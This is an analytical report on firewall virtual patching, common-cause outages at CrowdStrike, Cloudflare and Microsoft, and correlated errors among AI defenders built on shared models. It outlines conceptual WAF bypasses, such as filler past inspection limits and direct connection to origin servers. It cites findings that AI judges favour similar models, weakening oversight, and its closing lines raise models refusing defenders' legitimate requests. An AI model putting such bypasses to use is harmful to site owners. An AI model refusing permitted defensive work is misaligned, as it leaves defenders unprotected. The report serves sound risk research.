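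These defaults depend on how precisely a rule can recognise the attack. If harmless traffic rarely looks like the attack, a vendor can block the attack for every customer and few people will notice. Otherwise, blocking it would break some customers' sites and not blocking it would leave others open to attack, so the vendor tends to let each customer decide. This puts owners without staff to make that decision at a disadvantage.

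### What gets past the filter

Attackers can bypass a WAF by connecting directly to the server's address, and much of what runs PHP isn't a public website. The 24 compromised firewalls were network devices whose management pages probably were not behind an edge network. A clinic could have a well-protected booking page and an exposed firewall.

The filter can also have flaws. OODA Loop's *Critical Cloudflare flaw allowed hackers to reach web servers directly* describes a flaw in how Cloudflare handled the path used for certificate checks. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority requests a file at a fixed address to confirm who controls the domain. Attackers could send other requests through that path, and Cloudflare passed them on without the usual inspection. Researchers used this to reach sensitive configuration files on customers' servers. Cloudflare fixed the flaw in October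 2025 and reported no malicious use.

Large requests are another weak point. To examine a request's content, a WAF has to hold it in memory, so vendors cap how much they inspect. Cloudflare inspects up to 128 KB on Enterprise plans and the least on its cheapest plans, which small owners are most likely to use. An attacker can put harmless filler first and the attack after the cut-off, if the software behind the WAF accepts requests that large. In December 2025 Cloudflare tried to raise the limit to 1 MB for everyone in response to React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, but it went back to the old limits because of false positives. Its response to React2Shell also led to an outage.

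Some attacks are easier to detect in the server's reply than in the request. PHP2Shell could expose whatever PHP held in memory, including passwords and access keys. According to Cloudflare (2026), its rules for PHP2Shell used signals from both requests and replies, so the WAF could still keep exposed data from reaching the attacker if a request got through. Filtering replies wouldn't help against an attack that had already run code and opened its own connection out of the server.

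### How much the rules help

Most figures on how well these filters work come from the companies that sell them. Defiant, which makes the Wordfence firewall for WordPress, reported on 22 October that it had blocked more than 74,000 PHP2Shell attempts and probes and knew of no confirmed compromise among the more than 5 million sites it protects. This is encouraging but hard to interpret. Wordfence is a WordPress plug-in written in PHP, so on servers with mod_php it would start too late to stop an attack that takes effect before the site's code runs. Such an attack might also leave no trace that the plug-in could find.

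Cloudflare's count of millions of attempts measures how active attackers were, not how many sites would have been compromised without the rules. Many of the requests must have gone to sites that had already updated or never used PHP, and some probably came from researchers. The Delft lab's counts are independent of any WAF vendor, but they measure the attacks and give little evidence of how well the defence worked.

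A better test would compare break-ins on similar sites with and without a rule, preferably assigned at random. None of the PHP2Shell figures come from such a comparison. A vendor could hardly leave customers exposed on purpose, but it could compare sites that used the rule to block requests with sites that had chosen only to log them.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial of another measure at a chokepoint, alongside an observational study. The research covered 220 customers of a Dutch internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai. This malware takes over cameras, routers and similar devices, often by trying default passwords, and uses them to flood other systems with traffic. The provider quarantined some customers, limiting their connection to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. Others received this advice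 by email, and a control group received no notice.

Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined infections were gone, but so were between 58% and 74% of infections in the control group and in two other networks whose customers received no notice. Restarting a device erases Mirai from its memory, which probably explains much of that. The quarantine itself therefore accounted for around 20 to 35 percentage points, which is still a large effect. Emails had no observable effect compared with no notice. Only 5% of the customers who had cleaned their devices were infected again in the next five months.

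The failure of the emails matters most for the candle shop. Telling owners about a problem did little, even when the message was about their own equipment and came from their own provider. A measure that took effect whether or not they read anything did much better. But it also took away customers' normal connection until they acted, which a household may tolerate for an evening but a clinic could not. A default WAF rule is less disruptive because the site keeps running, but it removes the pressure to fix the flaw. The trial's numbers may not carry over to hacked web servers, where an attacker can install a back door that survives a restart.

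### What a frontier model adds

Nearly all of this protection comes from the chokepoint and would exist without a frontier model. In October 2013 Cloudflare added a WAF rule for a flaw in WHMCS, billing software for hosting companies, on the day the flaw became public. Hosting companies had to enable that rule themselves, and the main advance since then is that such rules are on by default. Molteni and colleagues mention no AI model in their account of the wp2shell rules, which were ready in time because WordPress's security team had shared the details. EconoTimes attributes the PHP2Shell protection to Cloudflare's ability to see incoming traffic, which also comes from its position in the network.

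A model could speed up the response. Cloudflare's rules came about 12 hours after the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and more than three days after the first exploit attempt in Amazon's records. An agent that examined odd requests as they arrived might have raised the alarm on 17 October. This would have been difficult, because one malformed request to a decoy looks much like the junk that servers receive all day. Amazon disclosed its finding only on 22 October, and may well have recognised the attempt only after learning what to search for. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would have done better.

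The larger gain may be in covering rare software. Security staff will always write a rule for a PHP flaw because it affects so many customers, but they have much less reason to spend an afternoon on a booking plug-in that 300 clinics use. If attackers exploit about four new flaws a day, most of those flaws probably affect less prominent software. A model that can read a published flaw and draft a rule reduces the staff time each additional rule takes. A model could also help maintain existing rules. Cloudflare says it tests its wp2shell rules against new variations of the attack, and a model could do the same for thousands of old rules that no analyst has time to revisit.

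If a freelancer wrote a checkout page for the candle shop alone, a flaw in that code exists on no other site, so no shared rule can protect against it. The shop needs a rule tailored to its own code. Cloudflare's Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation service drafts such rules, but only enterprise customers can use it, and they are more likely than small owners to have developers who could fix the code.

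Models also create more work for the maintainers who fix flaws. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation attributes the increase in reports to AI-assisted research. The team uses AI to check and group the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. As long as models find flaws faster than people can repair them, more owners will depend on virtual patches and will need them for longer.

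Vendors also have the least evidence that a rule is safe when it protects rare software. A new rule for WordPress checks a huge variety of legitimate traffic within minutes, so mistakes show up quickly. A rule for the clinics' booking plug-in might check only a few hundred requests a day. If it blocked patients whose surnames contain an apostrophe, the clinics might take weeks to connect the missing bookings with a filter they didn't know they had.

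## How one faulty change fails everywhere at once

A wrong rule for the clinics' booking plug-in would harm at most 300 clinics. A fault in software that every customer shares can stop otherwise unrelated hospitals, airlines and candle shops in the same minute. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They use "blast radius" to mean the number of systems a failure can reach and the severity of the harm.

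Defensive systems failed this way at CrowdStrike in July 2024 and twice at Cloudflare in late 2025, and both companies explained what went wrong in unusual detail. AI defenders caused none of these outages, but they would send their changes through similar channels to similar software, so the companies' accounts are good evidence of what one bad change could do.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of its Windows sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor collected a fixed list of values describing each use of a named pipe. CrowdStrike's engineers could send out detection files containing a pattern to compare with each value. Where a value didn't matter, they used a wildcard, which matches anything.

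The written definition of the list had 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for almost five months, because CrowdStrike's tests, including 12 automated cases picked to represent normal use, and its first files for customers all had a wildcard in the 21st position. The sensor never had to read the missing value. The new feature also passed a stress test on 5 March (CrowdStrike, 2024).

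On 19 July engineers added two sets of patterns to the detection file, and one set had a real pattern in the 21st position. Software in CrowdStrike's cloud checked the patterns against the written definition, which listed 21 values, and passed them. Nobody ran them through the sensor's own code before release. In its preliminary review, which Intelligent Tech Channels reprinted, the company said it had trusted this check, the original tests and the success of earlier releases.

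On each computer that received the file, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from the list the next time it examined this kind of activity. Its code did not check the list's length, so it read memory past the end. Because this code ran in the kernel, the whole computer crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. By then it had reached most of the roughly 8.5 million computers that crashed, which Microsoft put at less than 1% of all Windows devices. Computers that started up after the withdrawal were unaffected, as were Macs, because the file was only for Windows. Airlines and banks in China, which has tried to depend less on foreign technology, also ran normally.

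Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and many of them crashed again at every restart. Some recovered after several restarts on a wired connection, when the corrected file happened to download before the next crash. For the others, a technician had to go to each computer, start it in a reduced mode that leaves out most drivers, and delete the file. If the company had encrypted the disk with Microsoft's BitLocker, the technician also had to type in a 48-digit recovery key. Some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were back online.

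Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights that day, 4.6% of those scheduled worldwide. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. The cyber-risk modelling firm Kovrr estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. Both loss estimates come from models and cover different groups, so they give only a rough idea of the worldwide loss. CrowdStrike's standard contract limited its liability to the fees a customer had paid, so customers had to bear nearly all of their losses unless they had negotiated better terms.

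### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detector bases its scores on a list of traits called features. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that every five minutes a database query builds a new feature file, which Cloudflare then sends to every server in its network. Cloudflare wanted the file to spread quickly because bots change their behaviour quickly.

At 11:05 UTC engineers began changing database permissions to allow finer control over what each user's queries could do. As a side effect, the query that built the feature file gained access to a second, underlying copy of the table it read. The query didn't specify which copy to use, so it listed features more than once. Prince describes the file as having doubled, but the increase must have been larger, because the detector normally used about 60 features and the faulty file had more than 200.

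The proxy, the program that handles requests on Cloudflare's servers, reserved memory for no more than 200 features. Engineers had set this limit to stop the detector from using too much memory. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the proxy stopped with an error, and visitors saw an error page instead of the website. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots also turned away people.

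An automated test caught the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but engineers didn't stop the faulty files until 14:24. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database, so each five-minute run produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database it used. The whole network failed, recovered and failed again, which made Cloudflare's engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when the company's status page, which ran on another company's servers, coincidentally went down at the same time.

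Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Prince called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. The engineers had introduced the permission change in stages, but this gave little protection because the file it corrupted went everywhere at once.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

The next outage came 17 days later, during Cloudflare's response to React2Shell. Cloudflare was gradually raising the amount of each request that its WAF inspects when engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules could not handle the larger size (Cloudflare, 2025). The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through a different system, which sends changes to all servers within seconds rather than in stages.

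Cloudflare's engineers used a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a rule that misbehaves. Cloudflare had used it several times before, and the engineers followed its written procedure. Most rules block a request, log it or let it through, but the one they disabled started another set of rules. Nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule of that kind. The older proxy correctly skipped the second set, but a mistake that had been in the code for years made it look for that set's results anyway. It found none and returned an error to the visitor.

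The change went out at 08:47 and reached the entire network within a minute. Alarms sounded at 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service returned a minute later. In those 25 minutes, sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic returned errors. The failure affected only sites that used the older proxy and had Cloudflare's managed protection rules switched on.

The newer proxy, which had failed more visibly in November, handled the change without trouble because it is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake. Cloudflare was running both versions only because it had not finished moving customers to the new one, but running both kept most of its traffic flowing on 5 December.

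### A trusted file, instant delivery and a crash

In each case, the faulty input came from inside the company. Cloudflare expects mistakes and tricks in customer input, but it had not checked its own feature file as strictly, one of the things Prince promised to change. CrowdStrike did check its file, but only against a definition that described the sensor incorrectly.

Each company delivered its faulty change almost instantly because the change was a defence, or went through a channel built for defences, and the company had exempted that channel from the staged rollout it used for software.

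The component that received the input then failed closed. An owner can choose this behavior, as the hospital with the patient database might, but nobody had chosen it here. The programmers had written no instructions for handling a missing value or an oversized file, so the program stopped. If the bot detector had ignored the new file and kept using the previous one, few people would have noticed a problem on 18 November.

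Microsoft's edge network, Azure Front Door, failed in a similar way in October 2025, so the weakness is not specific to Cloudflare's engineering. According to InfoQ (2025), an accidental configuration change disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites for nearly nine hours. Microsoft acknowledged that an incompatible configuration had spread worldwide and blocked further configuration changes for about a week while it added safeguards.

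### Microsoft, 12 November 2026

The faulty change behind Microsoft's email outage had been in place for more than three months. In July 2026 the company updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, its email service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without problems. But it contained a flaw that made parts of a program wait for one another under heavy load. The problem was worse on processors with many cores, and Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker servers with fewer cores.

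Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) combines a statement by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna with traffic data from the monitoring service Kentik. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved onto the gateways that served Exchange. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was also out of service when the busiest hours of the American working day began. Microsoft's first report blamed the reduced capacity on an unrelated issue, but its final report (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to planned maintenance.

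When a server stopped responding, the network sent its traffic to servers that still worked. The extra load made those servers more likely to hit the same flaw. More than 80% of them eventually stopped responding, and after an hour Exchange traffic was down 84%. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region, but this failure spread beyond them.

Restarting the servers didn't help, because millions of mail programs were waiting to reconnect and overwhelmed each server as it came back. Connection attempts rose as much as 68% above normal. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the backlog alone can keep a system down after the original fault is gone. Microsoft also couldn't use its normal tools for undoing a change, which worked quickly only for recent ones, so its engineers had to write a new update. Kentik's data show traffic starting to recover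 nearly 18 hours after the collapse. Microsoft counts the outage as almost 24 hours, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

These gateways were not a defensive system, although Microsoft's final report lists Defender among the affected services. The same mechanism would work just as well at an edge network, which also directs visitors away from failing servers. Suppose a WAF rule needs far too much processor time to examine one rare kind of request. The rule could pass every stage of a careful rollout if few such requests arrived that week. When they become common, the first servers slow down and stop, and the network sends their visitors to other servers running the same rule. Redirecting traffic, normally a good response to a broken machine, spreads the failure when all the machines have the same flaw.

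### Losing the filter along with the website

During Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, some customers pointed their domain names straight at their own servers. Visitors could reach those sites again, but requests no longer passed through Cloudflare's filter, so attackers could reach them too. Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS estimated that several well-known sites bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours (quoted in Krebs on Security, 2025). Most of Cloudflare's traffic was back after three hours, so these sites probably stayed exposed much longer than necessary.

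Turner warned that developers may have left flaws in their code because Cloudflare blocked the attacks. A criminal who had been watching a shop could also see from its domain records that it no longer had Cloudflare's protection, and try attacking it again. One company Turner was helping saw a huge increase in logged requests and could not yet tell which were attacks. Part of the increase was traffic that Cloudflare would normally have removed before the company's server recorded it, so the increase doesn't show that anyone broke in.

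The danger is greatest for owners who depend on virtual patches. If Cloudflare had failed on 21 October 2026, a site that had not yet updated PHP would have had to choose between being offline and being open to PHP2Shell. Bypassing the edge network can also cause lasting harm, because it puts the server's real address in the domain records, where attackers can save it. After the owner returns to the edge network, attackers can still connect to the server directly unless the owner changes the address or blocks connections from outside the edge network.

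Many customers could not leave Cloudflare, either because they also used it to manage their domain names or because they could not log in to its dashboard, whose login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was failing. The candle shop would probably have been among them. If its checkout had an unpatched flaw, a few hours offline may well have been better than leaving.

A filter that fails open creates the same exposure without the owner doing anything, and possibly without the owner knowing. Failing open would have kept nearly every site running in both Cloudflare outages, but it would also give attackers a reason to look for inputs that break the filter.

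### AI and the outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage was the first of several in the United States within a week. The aviation regulator, several banks, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had failures, and many people suspected that AI was involved. Officials ruled out cyberattacks, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, thought the disruptions happened because companies were patching flaws on a much larger scale than before.

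*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that hurried fixes for flaws found by AI models had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a congressional official who described organisations pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the NSA and bank outages to badly implemented patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

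This explanation doesn't cover every case. A router problem in Arkansas caused the aviation outage, which led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. Microsoft traced its own outage to the July update and, according to Windows Central's *We are deeply sorry*, insisted that AI was not the cause.

Even where the explanation fits, AI is only known to have found the flaws. Forlini leaves open how far AI tools also influenced the fixes, for instance by exaggerating a flaw's importance or recommending many changes at once. Dougherty (2026) adds in the opinion piece *Bolting the Door* that AI agents often help write security updates, but he does not identify an outage that such an update caused. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced an outage to a security change that an AI wrote.

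The lack of reported outages caused by AI defenders is only mildly reassuring. Few AI defenders can yet change live systems without approval, so they have had few chances to cause an outage. Companies also tend to explain what a faulty change did without saying who or what drafted it.

The November outages are better evidence about the volume of patches. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, and Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026) gives 1,252 for November. Bank of America had 3,000 employees patching flaws and hired 1,000 contractors as well. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If finding flaws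 becomes much faster and testing patches does not, people either fall behind or skip tests. An AI defender that drafts hundreds of rules for a few analysts to approve could put those analysts in the same position.

### What gets worse when an agent writes the changes

An agent that makes many more changes than the people it replaces has to be much more reliable than they were to keep the yearly risk of a worldwide failure the same. Suppose that each change has a one in 100,000 chance of causing such a failure. A company that makes 1,000 changes a year then has about a 1% chance of at least one. If an agent raises the number to 50,000, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^50,000, or about 39%. To bring it back to 1%, each change would have to be about 50 times safer. These figures are invented, and the formula treats mistakes as independent, which mistakes by a single model would not be, but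 the proportion holds for any small risk.

The kind of change also matters. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed the first time an engineer used the 21st position, and Cloudflare's proxy failed the first time anyone used the killswitch on that type of rule. Both flaws had been harmless until someone made a slightly unusual change. A defender that writes rules for rare booking plug-ins and one-off checkout pages would routinely make such changes, and would probably trigger more of these flaws.

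A rule meant for one site can take down others. An edge server handles many sites, so if a custom rule for the candle shop's checkout crashes the proxy or uses up the processor, the other sites on that server fail too.

Speed makes it harder to stop a bad change in time. On 5 December the change reached every server about two minutes before the alarms. A response that starts that late can shorten the outage but can't reduce the number of customers it hits. A staged rollout holds the change at each stage until problems have had time to appear. When people needed 12 hours to produce a rule, a wait of half an hour hardly mattered. If an agent needs five minutes, the wait becomes the largest remaining delay, and a vendor in the middle of an attack will be tempted to remove it.

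An agent could also misread the outage it had caused. Cloudflare's engineers thought they were under attack for part of 18 November, and an AI defender trained to look for attacks might well make the same mistake. It could then tighten the filters or block more addresses, further changing a network that was already failing.

Simple automation has done comparable damage. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 29 September 2026 that affected OpenAI models hosted in a Swedish data centre region for almost six hours. Overloaded servers could not connect to their database, which was working normally, so a health check classed the servers as broken and restarted them. The restarts left fewer servers to do the same work, which made the overload worse. An agent with broader powers could make a similar mistake in many more ways, although unlike the health check, it might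 notice that the restarts weren't helping.

### What could get better

Several of these flaws would have been easy to find. Comparing two numbers, 21 and 20, would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, and the company had such a check in use eight days later. A language model reviewing the code could plausibly have spotted that mismatch, or the database query that did not specify which copy of the table to read. It could also write a separate test for every position in a detection file, a tedious job that people skip.

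More tests don't help if they share the original mistake. CrowdStrike's cloud software tested the file automatically and passed it because the software used the wrong definition. Microsoft's load tests ran on the wrong kind of server. An agent that wrote a rule and its tests from the same description could make the same error in both. The safest test runs the real change on the real software, preferably on machines whose failure would do little harm.

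The shadow mode of Cloudflare's newer bot detector should reveal a version that misjudges people. But if the shadow version loads on every server at once and its file crashes the proxy, the test could take down the network.

AI could probably save the most time in diagnosis. On 5 December Cloudflare took 21 minutes after the alarms to reverse a faulty change it had made three minutes before them. An agent that compared the alarms with a list of recent changes could perhaps have proposed the right reversal within a minute or two. Diagnosis would have been harder on 18 November, because the original change was in a database and the symptoms kept disappearing. But people took hours to find the cause, so even a partly useful agent could have shortened the search. The agent would have to run outside the network it was diagnosing, or it might go down in the same outage.

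No agent could fix every faulty change by quickly reversing it. Reversal came too late for the computers that CrowdStrike's file had already crashed, and Microsoft's change was too old to undo quickly. An agent that makes thousands of changes a day would also create many more possible causes to check for each alarm, which would use up some of the time it saved.

Some of the benefit doesn't require a language model. On 30 September 2026, a surge of updates left some of Azure's network gateways unable to fetch their configuration. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded locally stored copies of the last configuration that had worked. All of them were connected again by 22:36 UTC, more than three and a half hours before Microsoft's engineers finished reversing the underlying change. An edge server could also fall back on a saved copy of its last working filtering rules. That copy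 would lack the newest virtual patches, leaving the server unprotected against the flaws that attackers had most recently started to use.

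## Why defenders built on the same model fail together

Businesses that buy protection from two vendors rely on the two products failing separately. CrowdStrike's faulty file in July 2024 didn't affect Cloudflare's servers, for example, and Cloudflare's outages in 2025 didn't crash any laptops. Suppose a business's edge network misses one attack in 100, and so does the endpoint agent on its laptops. If the two products make their mistakes independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second product adds no protection, and one attack in 100 still gets through.

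AI defenders could weaken this separation in two ways. Rival vendors may use the same model, as Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both do with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Different models may also make similar mistakes, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

Defenders that use the same model don't necessarily make the same mistakes, because each vendor's harness gives the model different data and both companies still use older detection methods that involve no language model. But if the model has never learned that a technique is dangerous, a better harness may not make up for it.

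### The argument about Windows

Security researchers had a similar worry about Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared its dominance to a monoculture, where a farmer plants only one crop and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws and could be infected in the same way.

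Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. An identical spare server helps when a disk breaks, since both disks are unlikely to break at once, but a worm can infect the spare the same way it infected the original. Only a different kind of system is likely to survive. The trade association that published their report wasn't neutral, having already warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, but the argument holds for any dominant product.

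Diversity also costs money, because a company that runs three kinds of system needs staff who understand all three. In a mailing-list discussion of the report, Weimer (2003) pointed out that most companies with uniform systems had deployed no countermeasures against the recent worms. He would rather they spent enough to defend one kind of system properly.

Microsoft later found a way to add some variety within one product. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble code to make worms and viruses less effective, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). If a program's code sits in a different part of memory on each computer, an attack written for one location will often fail. An AI model has no close equivalent, because although its answers can vary from one request to the next, they all draw on the same training.

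### Programs that different people wrote

Diversification works only if different products have different flaws. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program from the same missile-defence specification without discussing it with the others. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

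Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but computers round numbers, so the programs went wrong in borderline cases. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, which suggests that people made mistakes on the hard parts of the problem regardless of who had taught them.

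Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was in a calculation that called for the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that runs through all three, which can be larger. Models from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. The programs from OpenAI's Codex agents never failed, so the choice of supplier made some difference.

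Ron and colleagues also let every possible group of three programs vote on the answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared, which probably explains why the worst groups all had 419 failures.

### How alike the mistakes of language models are

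*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the models matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

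Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but two defenders that both choose that option still fail together.

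Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, which makes their mistakes hard to compare. On a yes-or-no test, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the questions: 81% because both are right and 1% because both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for this:

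similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two models agreed on 91% of the questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A vendor that has one model check WAF rules written by another could therefore approve a mistake that both models would make.

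Later studies also found that AI models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

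*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 free-response mathematics questions, every model failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Estimating this share from how often pairs of models failed together gave only 2.1%. The estimate rests on few questions, but there is also a mathematical reason to distrust estimates based on pairs. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as chance would predict. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

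Whether a test offers answer options also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models 79 science questions with answer options, and every question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without the options, ten got no correct answer from any model. A defender reading a strange log entry has no list of possible explanations to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all defenders would miss the same thing.

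Sharing one model is still considerably worse than using similar ones. When Chen repeatedly asked one model the same questions, the errors had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of about the same accuracy.

### Shared mistakes in security work

Few researchers have measured this overlap on security tasks. In a test described in *QuiLL* (2025), models mostly recognised the same software flaws, and none reasoned correctly about several others. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), 14 models tried to repair 56 flaws. If one model could repair a real flaw, several others usually could too, and only one real flaw was repaired by just one model. Some of those models were small and are now old. Today's models can probably repair many more flaws, but they may still tend to fail on the same ones.

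False alarms seem to overlap much less. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models computer logs from 51 attacks and harmless situations. Of the false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models, and 19 came from four or five. This is evidence that two defenders can disagree usefully. But Anand and colleagues didn't compare missed attacks, because a missed attack often leaves nothing to compare.

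In 18 of the 19 shared alarms, the models relied heavily on names, such as "clear_logs" for a harmless scheduled task. If a popular backup program used that name, defenders from several vendors might make the same mistake and isolate the computers running it on the same morning. An attacker could also give malicious files dull names to avoid raising alarms.

### Ten thousand sites

If 10,000 sites each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, through a break-in or an outage, then on average 100 sites fail each year, whether or not the failures are related.

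If the sites fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of failures per year, a measure of how far a typical year is from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Almost every year has between 70 and 130 failures. If all the sites fail from one shared cause, no site fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 10,000 fail in the remaining year. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is about 995.

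A mixture of the two is more realistic. Suppose a tenth of each site's risk is shared. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of an event that takes down every site, and otherwise each site has about a 0.9% chance of failing independently. Chen uses a model of the same form to explain why all 67 language models failed together so often.

| How the sites fail | Average failures per year | Standard deviation | Chance that all fail in a year |
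|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 | about 10 | practically zero |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 100 | about 313 | 0.1% |
| All from one cause | 100 | about 995 | 1% |

In the mixed case, the correlation between any two sites is only about 0.1, but its effect grows with the number of sites. It multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 + (N − 1) × ρ, where N is the number of sites and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For ten sites, this factor is about 1.9, which a small hosting company might never notice. For 10,000 sites behind a chokepoint, it is about 990, and the correlation can dominate the risk.

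The correlations from tests of language models can't go straight into this formula, because they describe wrong answers, and a site fails only if an attacker also exploits the mistake and the other defences miss the attack. The right value for real defenders is unknown, but even a small correlation can matter.

Simultaneous failures are more dangerous than independent ones, even when the average number of failures is the same, because repair capacity is limited. Suppose technicians can restore 200 sites a week. If failures are independent, about two sites need repair each week, and each owner waits perhaps a day. If all 10,000 sites fail at once, the average wait is 25 weeks and the last owner waits 50. The candle shop could hardly survive that, and a clinic's patients couldn't switch to another clinic's booking page because it would be down too. The repair rate is invented, but technicians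 did have to visit many computers one by one after CrowdStrike's outage.

Past results are also a poor guide to the danger. In 999 years out of 1,000, the mixed group has about 90 failures, fewer than the independent group, so it looks slightly safer. A vendor who watched it for ten years would have a 99% chance of never seeing the shared event.

### When the model refuses or disappears

Defenders that share a model can also lose its help at the same time. This can happen if the model refuses a defender's request because it resembles an attacker's.

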